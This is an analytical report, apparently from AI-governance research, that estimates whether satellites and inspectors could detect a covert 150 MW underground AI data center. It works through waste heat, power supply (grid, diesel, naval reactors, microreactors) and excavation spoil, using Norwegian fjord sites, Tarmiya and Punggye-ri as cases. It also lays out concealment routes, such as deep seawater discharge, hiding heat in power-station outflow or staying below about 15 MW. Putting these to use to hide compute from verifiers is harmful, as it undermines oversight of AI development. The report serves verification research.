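Heat capacity here means the energy needed to warm one cubic meter of a material by one kelvin (K), which is the same size as one degree Celsius. Air takes about 1,200 joules and water about 4.18 million. A site that produces 150 MW of heat must get rid of 150 million joules every second.

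If fans blow air through the halls and it leaves 15 K warmer than it entered, the flow has to be:

150,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 15) ≈ 8,300 cubic meters per second

At 10 meters per second, which is fast for a ventilation shaft, that much air needs 830 square meters of exhaust openings, a little over the area of three tennis courts. The intakes need about the same area. Large mines commonly ventilate with hundreds of cubic meters of air per second, and a few with several thousand, so this exhaust flow would be unusually large for almost any mine. Letting the air warm by 30 K would halve the openings, but the exhaust would then be twice as far above the temperature of its surroundings and easier for a thermal camera to pick out.

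Water is far more compact. If the site draws water from a river or the sea, warms it by 10 K and sends it back, which engineers call once-through cooling, it needs:

150,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 10) ≈ 3.6 cubic meters per second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool every twelve minutes, but at 2 meters per second a single pipe about 1.5 meters wide can carry it. However, the site has to be near a large body of water.

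Cooling towers use much less water because they evaporate some of it, and evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.45 million joules:

150,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 61 kilograms per second, or about 5,300 cubic meters per day

This is under 2% of the daily flow for once-through cooling. Real towers' water use differs a little, because some of the heat warms the air directly and operators drain off some water to stop minerals from building up. The towers have to exchange air with the outdoors, and in cold weather the vapor often condenses into a visible white plume.

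These figures cover only the electricity the site uses. A site that burned fuel to generate its own power would also have to remove the generators' heat.

### Why the rock can't absorb it

Most of a data center's heat comes from its own chips, and cool underground walls help only until they warm up. Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, suggests that operators would save money on cooling because there is no sunlight, and adds that temperatures in some mines are close to perfect. This may be true only for a modest server room.

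A cubic meter of granite weighs about 2,700 kg and takes about 2.24 million joules to warm by one kelvin. A million cubic meters, which is a cube 100 meters on each side, warmed by 20 K would hold:

1,000,000 × 2,240,000 × 20 ≈ 45 trillion joules

The reference site produces that much heat in about three and a half days. A year's heat would warm a cube of granite about 470 meters on each side by 20 K. Water holds nearly twice as much heat per cubic meter as granite, but a million cubic meters of it in a flooded mine would still absorb less than a week of the site's heat for the same temperature rise.

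Even three and a half days is an overestimate, because heat moves through rock very slowly. In a year it gets only five to ten meters into a wall. If the halls had 100,000 square meters of bare rock and the operator let its surface warm by 20 K, the rock would be absorbing about 10 MW by the end of the first day. After a year it would be absorbing about half a megawatt of the site's 150 MW, and the rest would have to be removed some other way.

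The same slowness protects the ground above from warming up. Granite conducts about 3 watts per meter for each kelvin of difference. If the halls are 30 K warmer than the surface and the overburden (the rock on top of them) is 50 meters thick, the heat coming up through it is:

3 × 30 ÷ 50 = 1.8 watts per square meter

Heat conducted through the rock above a buried data center would reach the surface at about 1.8 watts per square meter, while the midday sun can deliver 1,000. The conducted heat would warm the surface by perhaps 0.2 K, and the rock would take a decade or more to get close to even that. At this rate, the warm area would have to cover about 83 square kilometers to carry away the whole 150 MW. The hillside therefore looks ordinary in a thermal image, and the places worth looking at are the vents, the towers and the pipes into the water.

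### What thermal satellites can resolve

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Its ability to detect a warm spot depends heavily on pixel size, because each pixel records only the average radiation from the area it covers.

The thermal pixels of Landsat 8, an American government satellite, are about 100 meters across. The reference site's 830-square-meter exhaust opening would fill only 8% of one pixel. If the opening were 15 K warmer than its surroundings, the whole pixel would look about 1.2 K warmer. A dry roof and a wet field can easily differ in temperature by more than that on the same afternoon.

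The British company SatVu has produced images with pixels 3.5 meters across. At that resolution, the same opening would cover nearly 70 pixels, each showing close to the full temperature difference. Air gives off little radiation at the wavelengths these cameras use, so an image would mostly show the grilles, shaft walls and machinery that the air has warmed. The real difference might therefore be less than 15 K, but it should still be obvious to anyone already looking at the right hillside.

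The most relevant public example is a thermal image that SatVu (2025) released of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show up as distinct warm spots, and the company says the pattern reveals which parts of the site are running. An ordinary photograph can't do that reliably. For a verifier, the best use of thermal imaging could be to check whether a known data center has shut down, as an agreement might require.

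The image is weaker evidence that satellites could find a hidden site. SatVu didn't name the facility, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) reports that Riot Platforms runs a 700 MW mine in Rockdale, which uses nearly five times as much power as the reference site. The mine's cooling equipment is outdoors, and its location is public. SatVu said the image showed near-real-time activity, but according to Space.com, the company most likely took it in 2023, before its only satellite, HotSat-1, failed that December. A single commercial satellite that might fail would be a poor monitoring system. Military satellites may do better, but governments keep their performance secret.

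Searching a whole country for a hidden site is also much harder than checking a suspected one. A country of a million square kilometers contains 100 million Landsat pixels, or about 80 billion pixels at 3.5 meters, and many of them are warm for other reasons. SatVu's earlier images showed heat trails behind locomotives and sun-baked parking lots. Taking images at night would rule out some of these false leads, because parking lots cool down after sunset and data centers don't. Clouds block the view at any hour. A verifier would probably need another clue, such as a power line or a new road, to decide where to point the sharper camera.

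### Rivers, lakes and the sea

Once warm water leaves the pipe, it mixes with colder water and the temperature difference shrinks quickly. If the reference site discharged into a river carrying 100 cubic meters per second, it would warm the river by 0.36 K after full mixing. A river ten times larger would warm by 0.04 K, and one ten times smaller by 3.6 K. Water close to the outfall would be up to 10 K warmer than the rest of the river, so an inspector in a boat with a thermometer could find the outfall. In cold countries, a warm outfall can also keep a patch of water free of ice all winter, which is visible in ordinary satellite photographs.

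Teague and colleagues worked out how much a cluster on the seabed would warm the sea. Their method treats the water passing over the cluster as a moving box:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

In one calculation, a 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide, whose heat mixes through 10 meters of water, warms the sea by less than 0.3°C if the current is faster than 0.17 meters per second. For a 150 MW cluster, the required speed is 0.125 meters per second. Coastal currents are usually well above 0.17 meters per second. A satellite would struggle to detect warming of less than 0.3°C because sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins.

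Calm water warms more. For a 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide, in a current of only half a centimeter per second, the calculated rise is 0.68°C if the heat mixes through all 35 meters of depth. In summer, when warm water sits on top of cold and only about the top 10 meters mix, the rise would be 2.4°C. A sheltered cove or lake would therefore be the worst place to hide the heat. These figures are rough bounds, since a real plume is patchy and some spots would be warmer than the average.

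A land site's heat can be easier to see than a seabed cluster's, because the outfall may be at the surface. Thermal cameras detect only the top fraction of a millimeter of water, but warm water floats, so a surface discharge tends to spread out in a thin layer where they can detect it. A calm water surface loses very roughly 35 watts per square meter for each degree it is warmer than usual. If all the reference site's heat stayed in the top layer of a lake, it would warm about 4 square kilometers, or more than 400 Landsat pixels, by one degree before the air carried the heat off. Water released at depth mixes with colder water on its way up, and in summer it may never reach the surface.

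The best evidence that satellites can detect a surface discharge comes from Younggwang, a South Korean nuclear plant. Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Ahn and others, who used satellite images to follow the plant's warm water up to 100 km from its outfall. But Younggwang generated about 5,900 MW of electricity, and a nuclear plant releases roughly two units of heat for every unit of electricity, so its plume carried something like 80 times as much heat as the 150 MW reference site's would. The result shows that the method works on very large surface discharges, but it is little evidence of whether the method would work at 150 MW.

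Sharper cameras don't fully solve this. SatVu's newer HotSat-2 also has 3.5-meter pixels, but it works at shorter infrared wavelengths than the satellites that measure sea temperature, which have much bigger pixels and compare two longer wavelengths to correct for moisture in the air. Teague and colleagues conclude that HotSat-2 doesn't close the gap for a seabed cluster. It might do better with a pipe at the surface, because a verifier would need only a sharp contrast between the pipe's water and the water beside it, not an exact temperature. The air above both is much the same, so it should affect both readings about equally.

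### Two data centers that already do this

At least two commercial data centers in Norway are inside mountains and release their heat into fjords. Both are publicly known, but they show how little outdoor equipment such a site needs.

Lefdal Mine Datacenter is in an old olivine mine on Norway's west coast, 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level. According to DCD's *Data mining* (2025), customers were using 80 MW of its capacity, a little over half the reference site's power. The incoming fjord water is 8°C, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. A separate loop of fresh water cools the halls and passes the heat to the fjord water through twelve heat exchangers, each able to handle 7.5 MW. Removing 80 MW of heat would take about 1.9 cubic meters of seawater per second if the seawater warmed by 10 K.

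The Lefdal Mine Datacenter has no evaporative cooling, so it needs no cooling towers, and analysts could not estimate its power by counting rooftop fans. According to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, the company says it also put the transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain to keep out intruders and drones. Its chief commercial officer told DCD "we're hidden", meaning that the neighbors have no big gray building to complain about.

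The 80 MW is capacity in use, which may differ from the heat released. A national supercomputer at Lefdal, for example, draws only 219 kW. But Lefdal could grow well past the reference site. The operator plans a second phase of 120 MW, which would bring the total to 200 MW, and hopes to add another 200 MW on a deeper level.

Green Mountain runs the other data center in six former NATO ammunition halls on the island of Rennesøy, near Stavanger. In *Ringvirkninger av Green Mountain sitt datasenter på Rennesøy*, an economic study that the company commissioned, Aslesen, Gierløff and colleagues (2024) put the site's capacity at 16.5 MW and expected it to reach 29 MW by 2029. Green Mountain's application for a pollution permit, *Søknad om utslippstillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2025), says the site has no external chillers because it uses seawater cooling. The site can still be seen from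 outside because its ten diesel backup generators have chimneys there.

The permit case also shows how much a verifier could learn from an outfall. Green Mountain asked the regulator to keep technical details from the public on commercial and national-security grounds. In the published copy of a letter from the company's sustainability chief, Follaug (2025), in *Sak 2025/13475*, the cooling capacity, the customers' load and the water flow are blacked out, leaving the temperature difference of 10°C as the only figure.

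Then the regulator published the permit. Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Tillatelse til virksomhet etter forurensningsloven* (2026) allows the company to discharge at most 1,300 cubic meters of cooling water per hour, at most 10°C warmer than it came in. Anyone can do the rest:

1,300 ÷ 3,600 × 4,180,000 × 10 ≈ 15 million watts

So the site may put about 15 MW of heat into the fjord, which is close to the 16.5 MW in the economic study and a tenth of what the reference site would release. Growing to 29 MW would take about 2,500 cubic meters of water per hour at the same temperature rise and would require a new permit.

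A state with a secret data center wouldn't publish its permits, but inspectors could measure the same two quantities, flow and temperature difference, with a flow meter and a pair of thermometers at the pipe. They wouldn't need to see anything inside the site, which might make heat measurements easier for a host to accept than a tour of the halls.

Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Vedtak om tillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2026), which gives the reasons for the permit, concluded that more than a decade of discharge had not worsened the fjord's environmental condition. The regulator still ordered a study, partly because Norway had never used temperature to classify its coastal waters. The ecological conclusion doesn't establish whether a thermal camera could see the plume, but Teague and colleagues' formula suggests that the plume would be faint. With a current of 0.1 meters per second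 and mixing over the same width and depth as in their first example, 15 MW would warm the water by about 0.04°C, and 150 MW by about 0.4°C.

Both Norwegian sites would make good test cases because their locations are public and their power is roughly known. Researchers could take thermal images of the two fjords in different seasons to see whether the waste heat is visible.

### Whose heat is it?

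A verifier who finds warm water cannot tell from the heat alone what produced it. A power station, steelworks or refinery may already be releasing more heat than the reference site would. A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity releases about 2,000 MW of heat. If that heat warms the plant's cooling water by 10 K, adding 150 MW from a data center to the same flow would warm it by 10.75 K. A verifier could calculate how much heat the power station should release and look for a surplus, but would need to know the plant's output and water flow to within a few percent. A paper mill or small factory would hide 150 MW much less effectively.

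Data centers also supply heat to other industries for reasons other than concealment. The Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* reports that 9 of the country's 18 largest data centers recover heat. At Rjukan, another Green Mountain data center sends its heat to a trout farm 800 meters away, and the cooled water can then return to the data center, according to Datacenter Forum. An outsider looking for the data center's outfall there might find only the fish farm's unusually warm tanks.

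Getting rid of 150 MW this way would be hard, however. Over a year that is about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, enough to heat nearly 90,000 homes that use 15 megawatt-hours each. Homes also need little heat in summer, while the chips produce the same amount all year. Lefdal's plan to warm a salmon hatchery would reuse only 20 to 25% of its heat, according to DCD. Such plans don't always work out, either. Computer Weekly reported that a lobster farm would take warm water from the Rennesøy site, but when the regulator issued the permit in 2026, Green Mountain still hadn't found a workable arrangement with anyone there. Any heat a neighbor does take also eventually ends up outdoors, through the walls of its buildings or in its wastewater.

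### How small a site has to be

All the flows in the heat balance scale directly with power:

| Facility power | Exhaust opening, air at 10 m/s | Once-through water, warmed by 10 K | Water evaporated per day | Warming of a river carrying 100 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 MW | 8 m² | 0.04 m³/s | 53 m³ | 0.004 K |
| 15 MW | 83 m² | 0.36 m³/s | 530 m³ | 0.04 K |
| 150 MW | 830 m² | 3.6 m³/s | 5,300 m³ | 0.4 K |
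| 1,500 MW | 8,300 m² | 36 m³/s | 53,000 m³ | 4 K |

A gigawatt site would release as much heat as a fairly large power station, and it's hard to see how a state could explain the heat without a power station nearby.

Whether satellites can detect a 150 MW underground site depends on where its heat goes. If the heat leaves through vents or cooling towers, a sharp thermal image of the right place should show that something very large is running there. The same is probably true if it leaves through a surface outfall in calm water. If the heat goes into deep, moving seawater or joins the outflow of a big power station, satellites could easily miss it.

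At 15 MW, heat released into the air is no longer decisive evidence. The exhaust would fill about seven of SatVu's pixels and warm a Landsat pixel by roughly 0.1 K, and plenty of mines and factories give off as much heat. A reasonable guess is that the threshold lies between 10 and 20 MW, not far above the size at which satellite searches for data center buildings also start to fail. Below that threshold, an unexplained heat source could support a verifier's existing suspicion but would rarely be enough to raise one. A site that releases its heat into a small, still lake might be an exception, since even 15 MW could noticeably warm the lake's surface.

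A state with newer chips could fit more computing under these limits. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW of IT power at a site due to reach that size in late 2026. At that ratio, with 20% added for cooling and losses, 100,000 H100-equivalents would release about 42 MW of heat. Removing it would still require about 230 square meters of exhaust openings or a cubic meter of water per second. Two more doublings in efficiency would cut the heat to about 10 MW.

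## How a closed or buried site would get its power

The reference site uses 150 MW of power day and night, and a state has five realistic ways to supply it. The heat that a buried site must get rid of comes from the electricity or fuel it takes in, and three of the five ways add to that heat.

| Source | What it uses to supply 150 MW | Extra waste heat | Main traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid line | One 220-kilovolt circuit | Almost none | Pylons or a trench, and a substation |
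| Gas turbines, 40% efficient | 900,000 m³ of gas a day | 225 MW | Pipeline, hot exhaust |
| Diesel generators, 40% efficient | 900 m³ of fuel a day | 225 MW | Thirty tanker loads a day, hot exhaust |
| Hydroelectric plant, 100-meter drop | 170 m³ of water a second | Almost none | Dam, reservoir, outflow |
| Reactor, 33% efficient | About 3 tonnes of uranium fuel a year | 300 MW | Cooling system, years of specialized construction |

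### Lines and buried cables

At 220 kilovolts (kV), 150 MW is only about 400 amps, which one ordinary set of overhead wires can carry. The wires are hard to see from above, but the pylons and the cleared strip beneath them are not. American balloons photographed such strips in the forests of the Urals in the 1950s. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's account from inside the CIA, describes how an analyst judged from the width of one strip that it probably held two 110-kV lines.

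A state can bury the line instead, as Iraq did at Tarmiya, a secret uranium enrichment plant north of Baghdad. The plant separated isotopes with large electromagnets, which use a great deal of electricity. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, who were among the inspectors there after the 1991 Gulf War, describes about 130 one-megawatt transformers in buildings beside the main hall. A 175 MW substation on the site supplied them, and a 30-kV underground line ran from the site to a major substation several kilometers away. A Federation of American Scientists profile gives 150 MW for the distant substation and adds that the site had no visible electrical capacity. By either figure, Iraq had hidden a supply about as large as the reference site's.

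Analysts knew of Tarmiya during the war but thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They learned largely by luck that it was important. A US plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The buried cable was one reason for the mistake. Another was that hardly anyone had expected Iraq to use electromagnetic separation, so nobody was looking for a plant that used that much power. Verifiers of an AI agreement would at least know what kind of electrical load to look for.

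Iraq had declared the plant a transformer factory, but once inspectors were inside, the amount of power supplied to it and the layout of the main building pointed to electromagnetic enrichment.

Burying a line also leaves traces for a while. Delivering 150 MW at 30 kV requires nearly 2,900 amps, which takes several thick cables laid side by side in a trench that runs to a substation. Old satellite images might show the freshly dug earth even if the trench is no longer visible.

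The absence of a power line is much weaker evidence. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on weapons proliferation, discussed a Syrian textile factory that some people believed was originally intended for centrifuges. One commentator saw no high-voltage lines at the site. The blogger wondered whether they were underground, which would have been a sign of deception.

### Diesel, gas and falling water

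Diesel holds about 36 billion joules per cubic meter. Generators that turn 40% of it into electricity would burn 375 MW of fuel to supply 150 MW:

375,000,000 × 86,400 ÷ 36,000,000,000 = 900 cubic meters per day

That is 30 loads a day for a tanker truck that carries 30 cubic meters, or one every 48 minutes. A 100-day training run would take 3,000 loads. A state could stockpile the fuel beforehand, but it would still need to have 90,000 cubic meters delivered, enough to fill 36 Olympic swimming pools.

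The other 225 MW of the fuel's energy becomes waste heat. With the data center's own 150 MW, the site would have to get rid of 375 MW. Much of the extra heat would leave in exhaust at several hundred degrees, which a thermal camera could detect far more easily than lukewarm water. Diesel is therefore a poor main supply for the reference site. A closed site might explain some of the fuel deliveries, though. Nine hundred cubic meters would fill the tanks of about a hundred fighter jets, so the deliveries alone might not look strange at a busy air base.

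Gas turbines of the same efficiency would give off the same heat but would not need the trucks. The reference site would burn about 900,000 cubic meters of gas a day, measured at atmospheric pressure. Compressed to fifty times that pressure, the gas would fit through a buried pipe less than 20 centimeters wide. The turbines would be harder to conceal than the pipe, because they would put out over 400 kilograms of exhaust per second at around 500°C and need large air intakes as well as stacks. A plant that also used the exhaust heat to make steam could reach 55% efficiency and cut the extra heat to about 120 MW, but it would be bigger and take longer to build.

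Hydroelectric plants burn nothing. Their output depends on how much water falls and how far:

power = efficiency × 9,810 × flow × drop

A cubic meter of water weighs 9,810 newtons, so at 90% efficiency, generating 150 MW takes a flow of 170 cubic meters per second with a drop of 100 meters, or 34 with a drop of 500 meters. The data center's heat would warm the larger flow by only 0.2 K.

Nobody can hide a new dam of that size, so a state would more likely draw power from an existing one. Davis and Kay report that much of Iraq's very large hydroelectric capacity went unused, which was one reason electromagnetic enrichment suited the country. A verifier can estimate from the river's flow and the dam's height how much electricity a plant could generate, and then ask where it goes, though the answer may be unclear in a country with spare power.

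### Naval reactors

Reactors solve the fuel problem almost completely, since a few tonnes of uranium would last the reference site a year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that a state could secretly power a data center this way. They cite the US Navy, which has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They write that setting up hundreds of megawatts covertly would be "non-trivial" but seems feasible.

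World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* confirms the count, listing 108 reactors in American naval vessels in mid-2019 and about 200 at sea worldwide. Navies also have long experience keeping reactor details secret.

A modern American submarine reactor produces about 210 to 220 MW of heat. If a third of that became electricity, it would supply around 70 MW, though naval plants tend to be less efficient than plants on land because they have to be compact. A submarine's own generators produce far less than that because most of its steam drives the propeller. The reference site would therefore need about three submarine reactors with new turbines and generators, or perhaps one reactor from an aircraft carrier.

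Malik (2025), in *Nuclear Developer Proposes Using Navy Reactors for Data Centers*, reports that HGP Intelligent Energy, a Texas developer, has openly asked the US Energy Department for two retired naval reactors to power a data center at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. HGP expects the pair to supply 450 to 520 MW and the project to need $1.8 to $2.1 billion in private capital. According to the technology site New Atlas, the company would modify the reactors and install them in a new plant on shore rather than run a cable from a docked ship.

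HGP's proposal supports the engineering half of Scher and Thiergart's argument, since a developer thinks the conversion is affordable. But the first phase would finish in 2029 at the earliest, more than three years after the application. A secret version would presumably take longer, since HGP has no reason to hide anything. It would also have to get rid of about 450 MW of heat, three times what the data center alone produces. Very few states have this option, because only six operate nuclear-powered submarines.

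Scher and Thiergart were mainly thinking of a cluster split into groups of 5,000 H100s, with each group drawing about 6 MW. No state needs a naval reactor to supply that much power. Diesel generators could do it with 36 cubic meters of fuel a day, a little over one tanker load, and many factories already have a grid connection that size. Their conclusion therefore holds up well for small sites, even without reactors. For a single 150 MW site, the existence of naval reactors shows little more than that covert nuclear power is physically possible for a few countries.

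### Military microreactors in late 2026

A government might prefer small reactors designed for bases from the start. The leading program is the US Army's Janus. In August, the Army announced five companies and five bases for the program, with up to $2.2 billion in government funding for fiscal years 2027 to 2031 (U.S. Army, *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors*, 2026). It expects the companies to build more than 20 reactors across military installations.

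Most of these reactors are very small compared with the reference site. World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* (2026) gives the output of three designs:

| Company | Output per reactor | Reactors needed for 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Radiant | 1 MW | 150 |
| General Atomics | About 5 MW, perhaps up to 20 MW | 30, or 8 at the larger size |
| BWXT | 20 MW | 8 |

Radiant's agreement covers up to 15 reactors for up to $750 million, and the whole order would supply a tenth of the reference site's 150 MW. At that price, $50 million per megawatt, reactors for the whole site would cost $7.5 billion, compared with roughly $4.6 billion for the data center itself at Epoch AI's figures. Later reactors should be cheaper, since the award also pays for development.

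None of the Janus reactors is running yet. A presidential order calls for the first Army-regulated reactor on a domestic base by September 30, 2028. BWXT plans to break ground in late 2028 and start its reactor in the early 2030s.

Test reactors have progressed faster. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, reports that four reactors authorized by the Energy Department had reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4. Valar Atomics built one of them in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Red, white and glowing blue*. A satellite might not have identified the structure as a reactor site. But a reactor can reach criticality at almost no power, so a test is weak evidence of how conspicuous a working plant would be. Antares, a Janus company, brought a test reactor to criticality in June. Its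 electricity-producing model was still under review in late October, according to Patel (2026), in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*.

So in late 2026, military microreactors are not an option for powering a hidden 150 MW site. This may change, partly because the site could come to need less power. With chips like those projected for Google's Omaha campus in 2028, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 24 MW, which two BWXT reactors could supply with power left over.

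By the early 2030s, some bases may openly have reactors of about that size, with their own guards and cooling equipment. The Army is also offering land on its bases for data centers that bring their own power. A verifier who saw a reactor on such a base could no longer treat it as unusual and would have to compare its output with the power the base plausibly uses.

### Sites that already use a lot of power

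These traces help a verifier most when a site is built on previously undeveloped land. A new 150 MW line into an empty valley needs an explanation, but a shipyard, smelter or weapons plant would account for the same line. Utility bills or grid data, if the host shares them honestly, would show a steady load, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is common to many industries.

The CIA faced this problem in the Urals, where several closed Soviet nuclear plants shared a grid with heavy industry. The agency tried two methods. Its economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what ordinary customers used and attributed the rest to the nuclear plants. Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for Boston's electric utility, tried to trace the power lines instead.

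Reeves worked from a magazine photograph of the grid's control room in which censors had taped over the names and meters. Over about eight months he matched the diagram on its wall to balloon photographs, accounts from returned prisoners of war and more than 100 Soviet publications. The nuclear plants stood out as large substations that no city needed. He also worked out that one big power station existed only to supply two of the nuclear plants, because its main lines bypassed the nearest industrial town.

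In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, and that the plutonium complex at Kyshtym used 150 MW, give or take 30%. A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July, and the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. Clouds covered Kyshtym, which matched the reference site in size, so the flight provided no check on his estimate there.

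This work shows that outsiders can measure a closed site's power use without entering it. But the margin of error at Verkh Neyvinsk was 150 MW in either direction, so the plant could have held a load as large as the whole reference site without noticeably changing the estimate.

Subtracting ordinary use from generation to find a hidden load would work less well at this scale. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (National Photographic Interpretation Center, 1961), which plotted power lines from overhead images, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. An error of just 3% of that, in the estimate of either generation or ordinary use, would be 195 MW. Modern images are far better, but they don't show how much current a line is carrying or what the customer does with it.

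A hidden data center could use electricity already supplied to a factory, such as an aluminum smelter. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 300,000 tonnes a year draws nearly 480 MW around the clock. If the owner shut down a third of the production lines and gave the electricity to a data center next door, the smelter's connection would look the same from outside. But the smelter would produce about 100,000 fewer tonnes a year, and a verifier could look for the drop in shipments of metal and raw material.

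Old weapons plants may have spare power connections even while they are still operating. Russia's enrichment plants switched to centrifuges, which use roughly a fiftieth as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment. If the lines that once carried 1,000 MW to Verkh Neyvinsk are still usable, they could supply several reference sites. To separate a data center's electricity use from the plant's, a verifier would need to know how much uranium the plant enriches, and a weapons state may be even less willing to reveal that than its electricity use.

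## Excavation, spoil and construction traffic

A state with enough spare electricity for the reference site still needs an underground space for the computers. Unless it already has a suitable cavity, it has to dig one and put the spoil somewhere.

### How much rock has to come out

Clymer's figure of roughly 2,000 square meters for 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, gives the floor area of the reference site:

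2,000 × 15 = 30,000 square meters

Halls 8 meters high leave room for pipes and cables above the racks:

30,000 × 8 = 240,000 cubic meters

The site also needs rooms for transformers and pumps, and tunnels wide enough for trucks. If these take up as much space as the halls, the state would have to dig out a total of 480,000 cubic meters of solid rock, weighing about 1.3 million tonnes. Broken rock takes up around 50% more space because of the gaps between the pieces, so the state would have to get rid of roughly 700,000 cubic meters of spoil.

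Removing the spoil would take nearly 50,000 loads in dump trucks that hold 15 cubic meters, or about 65 loads a day over two years. Piled 10 meters deep, the spoil would cover 7 hectares, about the area of ten soccer fields.

Rack density could change this estimate more than anything else. Clymer's figure works out at 5 kW per square meter, but according to Epoch AI, a standard 100 kW Nvidia rack occupies only about half a square meter. With 4 square meters of floor per rack to allow for aisles, 122 MW of computers would fit into about 5,000 square meters. This applies mainly to newer chips, because H100s usually sit in less dense racks. The transformers and pumps wouldn't shrink to match, because the site would use as much electricity and produce as much heat as before.

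| Assumption changed | Spoil | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 m³ | 48,000 |
| Floor area scaled by number of chips instead of power | 480,000 m³ | 32,000 |
| 100 kW racks, other rooms and tunnels unchanged | 420,000 m³ | 28,000 |
| 100 kW racks, other rooms and tunnels shrunk in proportion | 120,000 m³ | 8,000 |
| Chips like those projected for Omaha in 2028, drawing 24 MW | 120,000 m³ | 8,000 |

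The doubling for other rooms is a guess, and may be too high if Clymer's 2,000 square meters already includes some of them. But it's hard to get the spoil estimate much below 100,000 cubic meters without also assuming dense racks and very efficient chips.

### Two data centers that companies dug

Trentino DataMine, a partnership between the University of Trento and several companies, has built a data center called Intacture about 100 meters down in an Italian dolomite mine. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intacture* puts the excavated rock at 63,000 cubic meters. That figure is plausible. If each of the two server tunnels is 170 meters long, 12 meters wide and 7 meters high, their combined volume is about 28,600 cubic meters, so the builders dug a little over twice the volume of the halls. This is consistent with the estimate for the reference site, which also doubles the hall volume. The ratio would be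 higher if 170 meters is the tunnels' combined length, and lower if the 63,000 cubic meters refers to loose spoil.

Per megawatt, Intacture required 12,600 cubic meters of digging, four times the estimate for the reference site. *A Look at the World's First Data Center in an Active Mine* (Chapman, 2024) describes it as a 5 MW facility with about 1,000 racks. At the same ratio, 150 MW would require 1.9 million cubic meters. The difference comes mostly from the racks, which average only 5 kW each. A thousand 100 kW racks would draw 100 MW in the same floor space, but the builders would need room for twenty times as much power and cooling equipment.

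Intacture also shows how digging can blend in. The mine is still working, and *Take a look inside Europe’s first underground mine* (Farrant, 2025) describes stores of apples, wine and cheese in the same tunnels. The builders reused the rock. Hauling all of it away would have taken about 6,300 truckloads, or 17 a day for a year, from a place where people expect to see trucks full of rock.

Tencent's data center in Gui'an, in southwestern China, is much closer in size to the reference site, whose halls have an estimated floor area of 30,000 square meters. Data Center Dynamics reports that Tencent created more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels inside a hill 100 meters high, joining new excavations to natural caves. The five entrances are each about 15 meters high and have two floors. Assuming the tunnels are that tall throughout, their volume is about 225,000 cubic meters if the reported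 area counts both floors, or 450,000 if it counts only the ground floor. Tencent excavated less than that because some of the space was already cave.

The tunnels hold far less computing power than their size might suggest. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the whole complex has room for 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in the tunnels. At 400 watts each, typical for an ordinary server, those 50,000 would draw 20 MW. But Tencent has shown that a company can excavate halls of the right size. Guiyang government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024) lists the project as the only tunnel-category winner in that round of the national prize.

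Xinhua describes Tencent's finished site in Guizhou as covered in vegetation and, from a distance, no different from natural caves. Construction was much more noticeable, though Tencent wasn't trying to hide anything. Deng's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* reported at the time that workers bored the five entrances into one side of the hill, on a 51-hectare site, and that state television broadcast footage of them.

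### Measuring a tunnel by its spoil

Analysts have long inferred what is underground from the spoil piled outside. The best public example is Punggye-ri, North Korea's nuclear test site, which the website 38 North followed for years in commercial satellite images.

Color gave away a new tunnel in 2013. In 38 North's *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013), analysts point out that the fresh material was light gray, like the rock inside the mountain, while the dirt around it was brown. By December, more gray rock lay on top of new snow, so they knew that digging had resumed after a two-month pause. They estimated the heap at about 2,000 cubic meters in 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2013) and assumed a tunnel 2 meters wide and 2 meters high, just big enough to walk through:

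2,000 ÷ (2 × 2) = 500 meters

A little over a month later, the heap seemed to have doubled. In a follow-up under the same title, 38 North (2014) inferred that another 500 meters of tunnel had been dug, but warned that the depth of a heap is hard to judge from above.

The calculation seems to ignore that rock swells when broken. With 50% swelling, 2,000 cubic meters of spoil comes from about 1,330 cubic meters of solid rock, which would make the first stretch of tunnel about 330 meters long. The assumed width and height matter even more. If the tunnel were 3 meters wide and 3 meters high, the same spoil would come from a stretch only about 150 meters long. A verifier looking for a data center could avoid assuming a width and height, since the volume of the space matters more than its shape.

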